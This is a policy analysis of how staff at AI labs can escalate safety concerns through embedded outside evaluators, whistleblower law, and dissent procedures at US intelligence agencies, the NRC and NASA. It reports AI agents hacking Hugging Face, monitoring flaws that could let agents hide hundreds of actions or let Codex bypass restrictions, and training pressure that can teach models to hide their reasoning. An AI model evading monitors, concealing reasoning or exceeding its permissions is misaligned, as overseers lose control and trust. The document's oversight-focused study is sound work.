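Unclear rules on information probably contributed to both sets of dismissals. Aschenbrenner and Balesni each shared a document with outside researchers, and Balesni says he had permission and removed the secrets first. OpenAI insists that its policies were clear in 2026. They may well have been clear about the general duty to protect secrets, but it's less obvious that they specified which apps Korbak could use with METR's contractor or who had to approve a redacted document like Balesni's. In a passage thezvi quotes, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess." OpenAI could do that without conceding anything about the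 dismissals.

The public evidence can't show why OpenAI fired any of the four researchers, who, if anyone, leaked the details of Astra's design, or what the three said in the deleted messages. OpenAI's security team questioned other employees in the same leak investigation, and its records should show whether any of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs.

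## Can outside evaluators working inside a lab receive staff concerns?

Outside evaluators working inside a lab can receive staff concerns to some extent. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access close to an employee's and encouraged its staff to talk to them. OpenAI's terms with its outside assessors are more restrictive, and some require conversations with staff to go through the company. Neither lab seems to have made these evaluators an official recipient of concerns, so an employee who confides in one is heard by an expert but isn't promised a response.

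### Why an evaluator may hear a secret

A lab can decide which outsiders may hear its secrets. If it signs a confidentiality agreement with an evaluator and tells staff to cooperate, an employee who explains an unreleased model to that evaluator isn't leaking anything. Her contract probably forbids her to tell a journalist the same facts, and telling a regulator is risky if the danger doesn't involve breaking the law.

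Access to an outside evaluator helps people like the engineer who fears damage too small for SB 53 to cover. She could describe the danger to the evaluator informally, as long as the lab's agreement with the evaluator covers the subject.

An evaluator's job is to assess the lab, so he can treat an employee's concern as a lead, check it against the company's records, and publish what he finds without mentioning that anyone complained. The employee can therefore raise a half-formed worry without accusing anybody. But while a hotline report opens a case that the company is supposed to follow up, the evaluator has no such duty to her. He may decide that her concern isn't worth his limited time, and never tell her.

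The conversation may not be a protected disclosure either, because SB 53 and section 1102.5 probably don't cover disclosures to an outside evaluator. An employee who fears retaliation would be wise to also raise the concern through the lab's own channel.

### What Anthropic lets METR see and publish

METR's six evaluators have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

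For staff concerns, that encouragement matters more than the laptops. If a manager asks the researcher who noticed a skipped test why she mentioned it to METR, she can answer that the company encouraged her to. The test also falls within METR's remit, because METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto these assessments, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

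Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights but much wider access. An employee with a concern would benefit from knowing which tier an evaluator is in, because a first-tier evaluator could confirm the concern and still be unable to publish it.

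METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the model's design). If the company's lawyers have investigated an employee's complaint, METR might hear the complaint from the employee but be unable to see how the company handled it, because those records could be privileged.

The exclusion for architecture is probably more serious. An Anthropic employee who shared the dismissed OpenAI researchers' worry about opaque designs could presumably tell METR that a model was becoming harder to monitor, but might not be free to explain why.

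### What OpenAI has allowed

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research in for two exercises in the summer of 2026. The first began shortly after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and ran from July 21 to August 11. One researcher from each organization tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort and on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

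The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another could have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions.

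Withholding a working exploit is sensible. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, which weakens the case for keeping the details secret. But METR and Redwood haven't verified the patches and the public doesn't have the details, so for now there is no independent assurance that the problem is fixed.

In the second exercise, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face hack. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agreed in advance to let them describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report included over 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. They still judged that OpenAI had removed nothing important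 to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out.

OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry, which covered what the agents did but not OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Two employees had reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring months earlier, but investigators working within this scope were unlikely to examine how the executives responded.

The agreements that OpenAI announced on November 16 last longer. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, will work inside OpenAI for four months. Three of the terms would affect an employee with a concern:

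- If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
- Apollo must keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).
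- Apollo can't publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to the terms that thezvi quotes.

Requiring evaluators to find independent proof of what employees tell them is defensible. Employees can be wrong, and Sutskever's memo showed how much trouble secondhand claims can cause. An evaluator who had to confirm independently that a test was skipped would probably write a better report.

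Pre-approval is much harder to defend for staff concerns. The employee with the most to say may not be on OpenAI's list, and contacting Apollo would set off a process that alerts the company. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and request statements about things the assessors have learned informally, but this only helps if an assessor already knows whom to ask for, not if an employee wants to come forward quietly.

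At OpenAI, the researcher's concern about the skipped test would fall outside all four assessments because, as Thezvi points out, none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI describes the arrangements as a first phase and says it expects to deepen them.

### Has any lab accepted private interviews?

In October 2026, METR proposed that AI developers let evaluators interview staff privately, allow timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. It had already asked for the ability to interview staff after serious incidents, The Decoder reported.

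No lab appears to have publicly agreed, as a standing rule, to let outside evaluators interview staff privately. Anthropic comes closest, since it encourages staff to talk freely to METR, but published accounts don't establish whether Anthropic can find out who has done so. OpenAI's terms with Apollo are unfavorable to private interviews.

Anthropic once agreed to let outside evaluators interview its staff privately. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked the company's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees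 privately for one-to-one interviews.

METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published the review, and that employee's beliefs were broadly consistent with the company's answers. One interview is weak evidence about a company of that size. An open call also selects for people who are comfortable volunteering on a company system, who may not be the ones with something awkward to report.

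The list of assumptions may have been more useful than the interview. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for instance, that its model doesn't perform unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next. A company can answer that without revealing the model's architecture. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. An employee who knew an answer was false could then say which one without explaining the secret design, and the evaluators could press the company on it. This would partly make up for the ban on discussing architecture.

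METR's persistent questions exposed one mistake. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The error came to light without a whistleblower, but an employee who had noticed it could have pointed METR to it sooner.

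METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks. Evaluators could routinely ask every lab this question, which would give them an independent look at the escalation channel, especially if they could compare the company's answer with what staff told them in private.

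### The White House accord and its deadlines

Other labs now face political pressure to accept outside assessment. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord doesn't specify how it should work, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI says its November agreements support that commitment, which it describes as "independent assessments of our safety controls" in a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

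Deadlines were set on December 3. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

None of the reported commitments mentions reports from staff. A company could apparently meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who reads documents, tests safeguards and never speaks to an employee without a manager present. A rule on staff concerns would fit better in the January standards, since an escalation channel is an internal control. Even if they included one, the accord is voluntary, and Trump's description of it as "morally binding" would not help an employee in court.

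### What an evaluator can do with a concern

METR can probably judge a safety concern as well as anyone outside the lab, and better than most compliance departments, but it can't order the lab to act. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Those inspectors, however, work for an authority that can compel a bank to change its practices. If METR concludes that Anthropic should delay a model, Anthropic can still release it on schedule.

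Evaluators have some leverage because they can embarrass a company, and at least one, Apollo, has been willing to criticize its host. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, publicly complained that OpenAI wasn't giving the access it had promised and was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that Apollo could ask for more, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Infobae noted that neither named a specific request OpenAI had refused, so it's hard to tell who is right.

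Such willingness has limits when the lab chooses its evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions and took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. But they wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. An employee's complaint about a senior executive would strain the evaluators' relationship with the lab far more than a finding about software. OpenAI also gets to approve the members of many of the assessment teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

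The labs fear that evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. According to The Indian Express, the labs and evaluators have discussed barring people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, and having lab employees observe the evaluators as they work.

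Keeping an evaluator at one lab protects secrets without burdening the employee. An observer in the room would protect secrets too, but would stop almost anyone from criticizing a manager. According to the same article, information that a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Restricting what information evaluators take out of the lab is therefore better than restricting whom they meet inside it.

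Staff may avoid approaching the evaluators even without an observer present, especially since OpenAI dismissed Korbak, its contact for METR, for reasons the two sides dispute. At both labs, the evaluators work on company equipment, which the company could presumably search in a leak investigation. The evaluators at OpenAI also can't read the internal Slack, where they might have seen concerns without staff having to approach them.

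Evaluators could reduce that fear by making interviews routine. When only people with complaints go to see METR, a visit reveals that someone has a complaint. If METR talked privately to forty people chosen from across a lab, including some picked at random, a manager who saw the researcher leave METR's office would learn very little.

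## How do intelligence, nuclear and space agencies route dissent past a superior?

US intelligence staff can take a complaint involving classified information to an inspector general and from there to Congress. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US civilian reactors, can have a panel of colleagues review a decision they disagree with. NASA engineers can appeal a decision one level at a time, up to the head of the agency. The people who receive these complaints and appeals have real power over the outcome, unlike METR at Anthropic.

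The intelligence route deals with secrecy most like an AI lab's, but its record is discouraging. Its two best-known cases both stalled with officials who were accused in the complaint or worked for the person accused.

### From the employee to Congress

The intelligence community's inspector general, an internal watchdog, sits inside the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees 18 agencies and other bodies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. Employees and contractors can report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general. This can be a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity; a false statement to Congress about such an activity; or retaliation for reporting either. Differences of opinion on public policy don't count. By that standard, a lab researcher who can show that her company hid a failed test would probably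 have a case, but thinking that the company is moving too fast would not be enough.

The route has four steps, according to DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, and the current text of a parallel statute in PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*:

1. The employee gives the inspector general a written complaint and confirms that she intends to report it to Congress. If she can't put it in writing, the inspector general must write it down for her.
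2. Within 14 calendar days, the inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible and sends it to the head of the agency.
3. The agency head has 7 calendar days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. He may add comments.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may contact the committees herself. She must first give notice through the inspector general, then obtain and follow the agency head's directions on how to do it securely.

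The 14-day period used to start when the complaint arrived. Since December 2024 it has started when the employee confirms that she intends to tell Congress, so an employee who forgets to confirm this may be waiting even though the period hasn't started. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives the older rule.

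Congress also changed the law that month to cover people who come across evidence they had no clearance to see, a problem AI labs share. If they take the evidence to an inspector general and follow the security procedures, the law now treats the disclosure as authorized, although they can still be penalized for storing or removing the material improperly.

The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days. But she can't challenge any of these decisions in court.

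### How independent is the inspector general?

The inspector general reports to the Director and works under the Director's general supervision, according to a copy of the statute published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). Only the President can remove the inspector general, and the President must give the intelligence committees written reasons 30 days in advance. The Director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the committees within seven days.

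The inspector general of the intelligence community is formally entitled to direct access to everything, however secret. But the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) says that his staff have no technical access to most records outside the Director's own office. To get them, they often rely on parts of an agency that may be closely associated with the people under investigation, or even led by them, which creates opportunities for concealment. A lab's compliance officer has the same problem if they must ask a research team for that team's logs.

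Few people use the urgent-concern procedure. The same office received seven such complaints in the six months to March 2026 and sent none to Congress. Three didn't meet the definition, two came from people the procedure doesn't cover, one complainant withdrew, and one case was still open. The office rejected one of the three partly because the complainant had no firsthand knowledge of the officials' intent and no documents. After the 14-day deadline, it received more evidence and said it might reconsider the matter under its other powers. Short deadlines can lead an office to reject a complaint before the evidence arrives, which would be worse in a system where a rejection was final.

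Investigations of retaliation take much longer. The inspector general's office completed six in that half-year, and four of them have 2023 case numbers. It partially substantiated one complaint and did not substantiate the other five. That could mean most of the complaints were wrong, or that retaliation is hard to prove years later.

### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained about a phone call in which President Trump had asked Ukraine's president for investigations that could help his re-election. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. He sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, who had seven days to forward it to the committees.

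Maguire didn't forward the complaint in time. DeVine recounts that the White House Counsel's Office told Maguire that executive privilege, the President's right to keep some communications confidential, protected much of it. Maguire's office also consulted the Justice Department, whose *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the President's call wasn't an intelligence activity, so the complaint wasn't an urgent concern and Maguire had no duty to forward it.

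The legal argument wasn't frivolous, and it is fairly normal for an acting official to ask for legal advice about a complaint against the President. But both offices Maguire consulted worked for the President. The law required him to pass the complaint on, and he acted as if the executive branch could reconsider the law's definition.

Atkinson got around this by using a separate rule, which requires an inspector general to tell the intelligence committees immediately about any difference with the Director that the two can't resolve. He told the committees that a complaint existed and that he and Maguire disagreed about it, without revealing its contents. The committees demanded the complaint and received it in late September, and the House impeached Trump that December.

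In 2022 Congress closed this gap by giving inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. It did less to protect the inspector general from removal. Trump had told Congress in April 2020 that he was removing Atkinson.

### The complaint about the Director

The process next stalled at the fourth step. In spring 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report and that an agency's legal office had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department, both for political purposes. According to news reports, the first allegation was about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. She denied any wrongdoing.

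The fullest chronology comes from a letter by the employee's lawyers at the nonprofit law firm Whistleblower Aid (2026), who are not neutral. According to the letter, the employee began in April with a single page that left out the most restricted details because they didn't know who would read it. Investigators then asked for the evidence and explained where to send it, and the employee completed the complaint on May 21.

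On June 6 the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, told the employee that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she couldn't determine whether they appeared credible. The same day, the employee gave notice that they intended to go to the committees and asked for the Director's security directions. Three days later, after receiving new evidence, Johnson decided that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still couldn't assess the second. The employee's lawyers say nobody told their client about this decision until February 2026, although the law requires notice within three days.

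For months, the inspector general's office asked the Director's lawyers at least monthly for the security directions but did not receive them, according to a letter by Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, reported in Bertrand (2026), *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*. The Director's general counsel told Fox after his confirmation in October that the complexity of the classification had contributed to the delay. *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress* (CBS News) also cites a government shutdown and turnover in Gabbard's office. She gave her approval on January 30, 2026, and Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on February 2, 241 days after the employee had asked.

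Gabbard's best argument that she didn't break the law is about the deadline. Martina reported in *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress* that she said the 21 days (14 plus 7) apply only to a complaint that the inspector general finds both urgent and apparently credible. She is right about that. The law sets no deadline for security directions, and even the employee's lawyers conceded that her office might be "technically correct" on this point, though they argued that no reasonable person would read the law as permission to wait forever.

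Gabbard also said that she hadn't known until December 4 that she needed to give directions. If so, her lawyers had held a request that only she could grant for six months. That would mean she didn't deliberately block the complaint during those months, but it makes the route look worse, because an employee can do nothing about a request that doesn't reach the person who can grant it. She described her approval of the transfer as "immediate action," but it took another eight weeks.

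Congress also received less than the employee had wanted to give it. Fox showed the complaint to the Gang of Eight (the leaders of both parties in each chamber and of the two intelligence committees), who had to return it after reading it. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the complaint was heavily redacted, and Gabbard's office refused to provide the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege. As of February 24, the employee still had no directions for meeting with the committees.

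The employee couldn't safely go ahead without them. That month, Gabbard's general counsel warned the employee's lawyer that the lawyer or the employee could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material improperly, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). So the employee needed permission from Gabbard, the person they had accused.

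The fourth step exists so that Congress can check an inspector general's judgment on complaints he doesn't believe. Congress can't do that if the accused official controls when the complaint arrives. There is a good case that Congress missed little in this instance. *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (Klepper, 2026) reported that two inspectors general doubted the complaint and that the Republican leaders of both intelligence committees rejected it after seeing it. There were also real grounds for secrecy, as Fox called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint.

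The law's rule for conflicts of interest wouldn't have helped. If an agency head decides that a complaint puts her in conflict, she returns it to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence instead. But the agency head judges her own conflict, and if the complaint is about the Director, the inspector general has nobody higher to send it to.

A bill now before the Senate would limit the delay. Section 306 would require inspectors general to provide the security guidance within seven calendar days of learning that a whistleblower intends to contact the committees, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Apparently, the person who may be accused would no longer have the task of providing that guidance.

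It wouldn't settle who gets to use the route. Fox wrote that if the same complaint came to him now, he would probably decide that it wasn't an urgent concern. On his office's flow chart, the procedure for such a complaint ends before the fourth step. DeVine reads the original 1998 law more generously, as a way to inform Congress even if the complaint doesn't count as urgent. OpenAI's distinction between misconduct and safety concerns gives similar power to whoever classifies a report.

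### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

The NRC's procedures are for technical disagreement, so nobody has to allege wrongdoing to use them. An engineer who thinks a reactor's cooling analysis is too optimistic believes her manager has made a mistake, not committed a crime. Most AI safety concerns are also about suspected mistakes.

An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can object before or after a decision. Many NRC documents need the agreement of several people before a manager signs them. Under the agency's 2014 directive on non-concurrence, an employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to agree and explain why in writing. The employee's supervisor and the managers responsible for the document add their responses, and the whole record goes to the signing manager, who can still sign but can't later claim not to have heard the objection.

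Once the agency has taken a position, she can file a Differing Professional Opinion, or DPO. Under the 2015 directive on these, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The employee sets out the agency's position, her own view, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change course.
2. The director of the responsible office appoints a panel, usually three people with relevant expertise who had no part in the disputed decision. The employee can propose candidates for one of the places.
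3. The panel interviews her, studies the evidence and writes a report.
4. The office director sends her a written decision with reasons.
5. She can appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, the NRC's most senior staff official. A few offices report directly to the commissioners, who hear appeals from those offices.

When a case is over, the NRC can remove sensitive material and publish the file if the employee wants it to. Outsiders can therefore often read the objection, the panel's analysis and the decision. No AI lab has published anything like this.

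Michael Peck used both procedures. He had been the senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, and he argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake it harder than its license allowed for. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a DPO in 2013. He thought the plant should have shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand the shaking. The panel and then the office director disagreed with him, and the Executive Director rejected his appeal in September 2014.

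The plant kept running throughout, because filing a DPO doesn't suspend the decision it disputes. That is reasonable as a general rule, since otherwise any one employee could close a power station, but it is harder to defend when the employee turns out to be right. The Associated Press obtained Peck's objection before the NRC published the file, so even a process that ends in publication can be slow enough for someone to leak the objection first.

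The panel's independence is limited because its members work for the NRC, and it only advises. The director of the responsible office makes the first decision and may have approved the position the employee is disputing. The appeal is supposed to correct for that.

Staff file only a handful of DPOs in a typical year, at an agency with nearly 3,000 employees. Managers may be resolving most disagreements in conversation, as the directive encourages, or people may think filing is risky or pointless. An internal NRC study in 2018 gives some support to the second explanation. Some employees who had raised differing views believed that doing so had damaged their careers, and others were reluctant to speak up because of what they thought had happened to colleagues. They may be mistaken, since an employee whose objection failed may see reprisal in an ordinary bad appraisal, but these beliefs still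 affect whether others file.

Some staff have gone outside the internal dissent procedures. In 2016, seven Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineers, acting as private citizens, petitioned the agency to order reactor owners to fix an electrical vulnerability that affected nearly every US plant or shut the plants down. Any member of the public can file this kind of petition. It put their objection on the public record from the start, which a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) wouldn't have done.

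The NRC's leadership has faced much more political pressure since then. In May 2025 Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Neither step changed the DPO process. But every appeal ends with people who answer to the commissioners, and an engineer who thinks a review needs two more years now disagrees with a presidential order as well as with her boss.

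### The pictures NASA's engineers didn't get

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers couldn't tell from the launch film how badly the wing was damaged, so they wanted the military to photograph it in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report counted three separate requests for pictures, none of which produced any, and eight missed opportunities to find out more. On February 1 of that year, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

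Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team that assessed the damage, sent his request for pictures through his own engineering managers rather than the managers running the mission. When Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, heard that somebody was asking the military for help, she tried to find out who had a formal requirement for pictures. The people she asked didn't know of one, and the request was dropped. She never spoke to Rocha's team about it, but nobody was hiding a secret or punishing a whistleblower.

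Rocha wrote an angry e-mail saying this was the wrong answer and showed it to a colleague, but didn't send it to his superiors. He told investigators he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

The board's most useful point is that the managers reversed the burden of proof. Engineers normally have to show that the shuttle is safe before a launch, but here the managers assumed it was safe and the engineers had to show that it wasn't. They needed the pictures to do so, but couldn't get them without first showing a need for them.

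The researcher who noticed a skipped safety test is in much the same position. If her manager asks for evidence that the model is dangerous, she can't provide the best evidence, because it would have come from that test.

### NASA's second line of authority

The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on any exceptions. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

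NASA eventually built a broader version, which it calls technical authority. A project manager still runs each project, but works alongside engineers, safety specialists and medical officers who report through separate lines to the agency's chief engineer, chief of safety and chief medical officer. The project doesn't pay for their oversight, so the manager can't cut their budget for raising objections. The manager needs their agreement before accepting certain safety risks, and if astronauts' lives are at stake, someone must ask the astronauts too.

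Anyone on a NASA project can also formally dissent. When a decision goes against them, NASA's rules let them agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and ask a higher level to review it. The second option is useful because it lets people record a doubt without starting a dispute.

If she chooses the third option, she and the decision-maker write up the dispute together, setting out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The paper goes to the next level of both the project's management and the technical authority. If she still disagrees with the answer, she can appeal one level at a time, up to the Administrator, who runs NASA. When there isn't time for a written case, the two sides can argue it in person, with everyone affected in the room, and write it up afterwards.

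Writing down the agreed facts would have helped in 2003. Ham and Rocha would have had to discover that they had never discussed whether pictures were useful, and so had not disagreed about it.

The best-known test of NASA's dissent process came in 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's second flight after the Columbia accident. NASA's chief engineer and its chief of safety both recommended against launching, because foam could still come off one part of the tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to both but decided to launch, and Discovery flew safely. Neither man had appealed the decision, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

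The safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, any more than Columbia's earlier flights had shown that foam was harmless. But the process worked as a channel for dissent. Griffin knew exactly who objected and why when he took the risk, so he couldn't have denied being warned, and the public knew before the launch.

All this depends on the Administrator wanting to keep the second line strong. In July 2025 hundreds of current and former NASA employees backed the Voyager Declaration, some anonymously. In this open letter against budget and staff cuts, they also objected to changing technical authority for any reason other than safety and warned that a culture of silence was returning. They addressed the letter to the acting Administrator but also published it, which suggests that they didn't expect much from a private appeal.

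### How the three compare

| | Intelligence | NRC | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see the material | The inspector general and the intelligence committees, but the agency head controls how the employee contacts the committees | Panel members inside the agency, who already hold clearances | Managers and technical authorities, most of whom already work on the project |
| Who must answer in writing | The inspector general must report each action within 3 days, but nobody has to answer the substance | The office director, then the Executive Director on appeal | The decision-maker at each level |
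| What happens at a deadlock | The inspector general tells Congress; if security directions don't come, the employee waits | The Executive Director or the commissioners decide | The Administrator decides |
| Who outside can see the result | Members of Congress; the public sees summaries | The public, if the employee agrees and after redaction | No automatic publication, though major launch disputes may become public |

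The intelligence route takes a concern furthest outside the agency but gives the employee the least feedback, and she may never learn what anyone thought of her argument. An NRC engineer gets a reasoned answer from experts, but the case usually stays within the agency until it is over. NASA's route is probably the fastest of the three, since the people who hear the dissent already know the project and can meet the same day.

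This pattern exists because it takes more work to get secret information safely to a more independent recipient, and the process can stall at each extra step. At NASA, the information hardly has to be transferred.

### What a private lab could copy

AI labs have a big advantage over intelligence agencies because they own most of their secrets. A lab can state in writing, before there is anything to report, that a named director or three named outside experts may see anything an employee brings them. Complicated classification rules are therefore a much weaker excuse for a lab than for an intelligence agency, except on government projects with classified material.

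The Gabbard case is still a warning to labs that permission to use an escalation route shouldn't depend on anyone who could be the subject of a complaint. Suppose a lab tells staff that they may take confidential evidence to the board once the security team has approved a method. The security team could block a complaint without refusing it, by delaying approval, and the security chief may do this if the complaint is about him.

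NASA resembles AI labs more closely in other ways. It builds and flies its own machines on a schedule, and its engineers and managers usually want the same thing. The NRC mostly judges reactors that others run, so its managers have less pride at stake. Labs could adopt NASA's written statement of agreed facts almost unchanged, at very little cost. Copying the second line of authority would cost more, because labs would have to pay capable people who can hold up a release and whose budgets and bonuses don't depend on it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has some of this role, but it can only advise.

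A panel like the NRC's would suit technical disputes that OpenAI's Compliance department now sends to unnamed experts. The larger labs have enough researchers to find three who had no part in the disputed decision. It would be harder to find three with no stake in the outcome, since most of them hold shares in the company, whereas an NRC engineer's pay doesn't go up when a reactor gets its license.

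Companies can also dismiss employees more easily than federal agencies can. Most federal staff have civil service protections that make dismissal slow, although intelligence staff have fewer. A Californian lab can usually fire someone immediately, with any dispute over the reason coming afterwards. A procedure that asks people to sign their names, as the NRC's and NASA's do, is therefore riskier for a lab employee.

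Congress is the part of these systems that a lab would find hardest to replace. In 2019 the complaint moved forward because the committees could put pressure on the officials who were holding it. The committees don't work for the Director, who can't remove them. No comparable body oversees a lab. California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office can receive reports, but neither can demand every stalled complaint from a lab in San Francisco. The NRC's and NASA's procedures end with the head of the agency. A company that copied them would have a process that ended with its chief executive, so it would have nowhere to send a complaint about its chief executive, such as Sutskever's.

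That leaves the board, which at least has the legal power to overrule and replace executives. Atkinson's duty in 2019 would be easy to adapt for it. If the person running the channel and management can't agree on how to handle a report, that person would have to tell the independent directors within days, even if they can't yet share what the report says. Anthropic's quarterly updates give its board some of the same information, but Maguire's seven days would have run out long before a quarterly update arrived.

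## How can a report carry secret details without exposing the reporter or the secret?

A lab can usually protect a secret by letting the recipient of a report read the evidence where the lab already keeps it. Protecting the reporter is harder, because when only a few people know a fact, any report that mentions it points to them, even if it was submitted anonymously.

The two aims can also conflict. A detailed report is easy to check but shows how much the reporter knew. Leaving out details reveals less at first, but the recipient may then have to question other people, and those questions can expose the reporter.

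### Keeping the secret where it is

The simplest precaution is to omit technical details, as Anthropic tells its staff to do. But if an engineer is worried about a change to the training code, omitting them gives the recipient little more than her word to go on.

*Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented report about a manager who pours toxic resin into a sink. The safest version includes only that somebody poured a liquid into something, somewhere in the company, on some date. Neither the company nor a court would follow up such a vague report.

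The engineer could instead write a pointer report, which refers to the evidence without copying it. She identifies the file and the date of the change, and explains what to look for. The code stays on the company's servers, where a recipient with access can open it. Someone who steals the report learns roughly where the problem is but doesn't get the code.

A pointer is useless if someone deletes the file or the recipient can't open it. The people running the channel therefore need their own access to the company's records, and they should save a copy of the file as soon as a report arrives. The engineer can also include a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. If anyone edits the file, the same calculation gives a different string, and nobody can practically recover the code from the string. None of this helps with a concern that left no record, such as a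 spoken order to skip a test.

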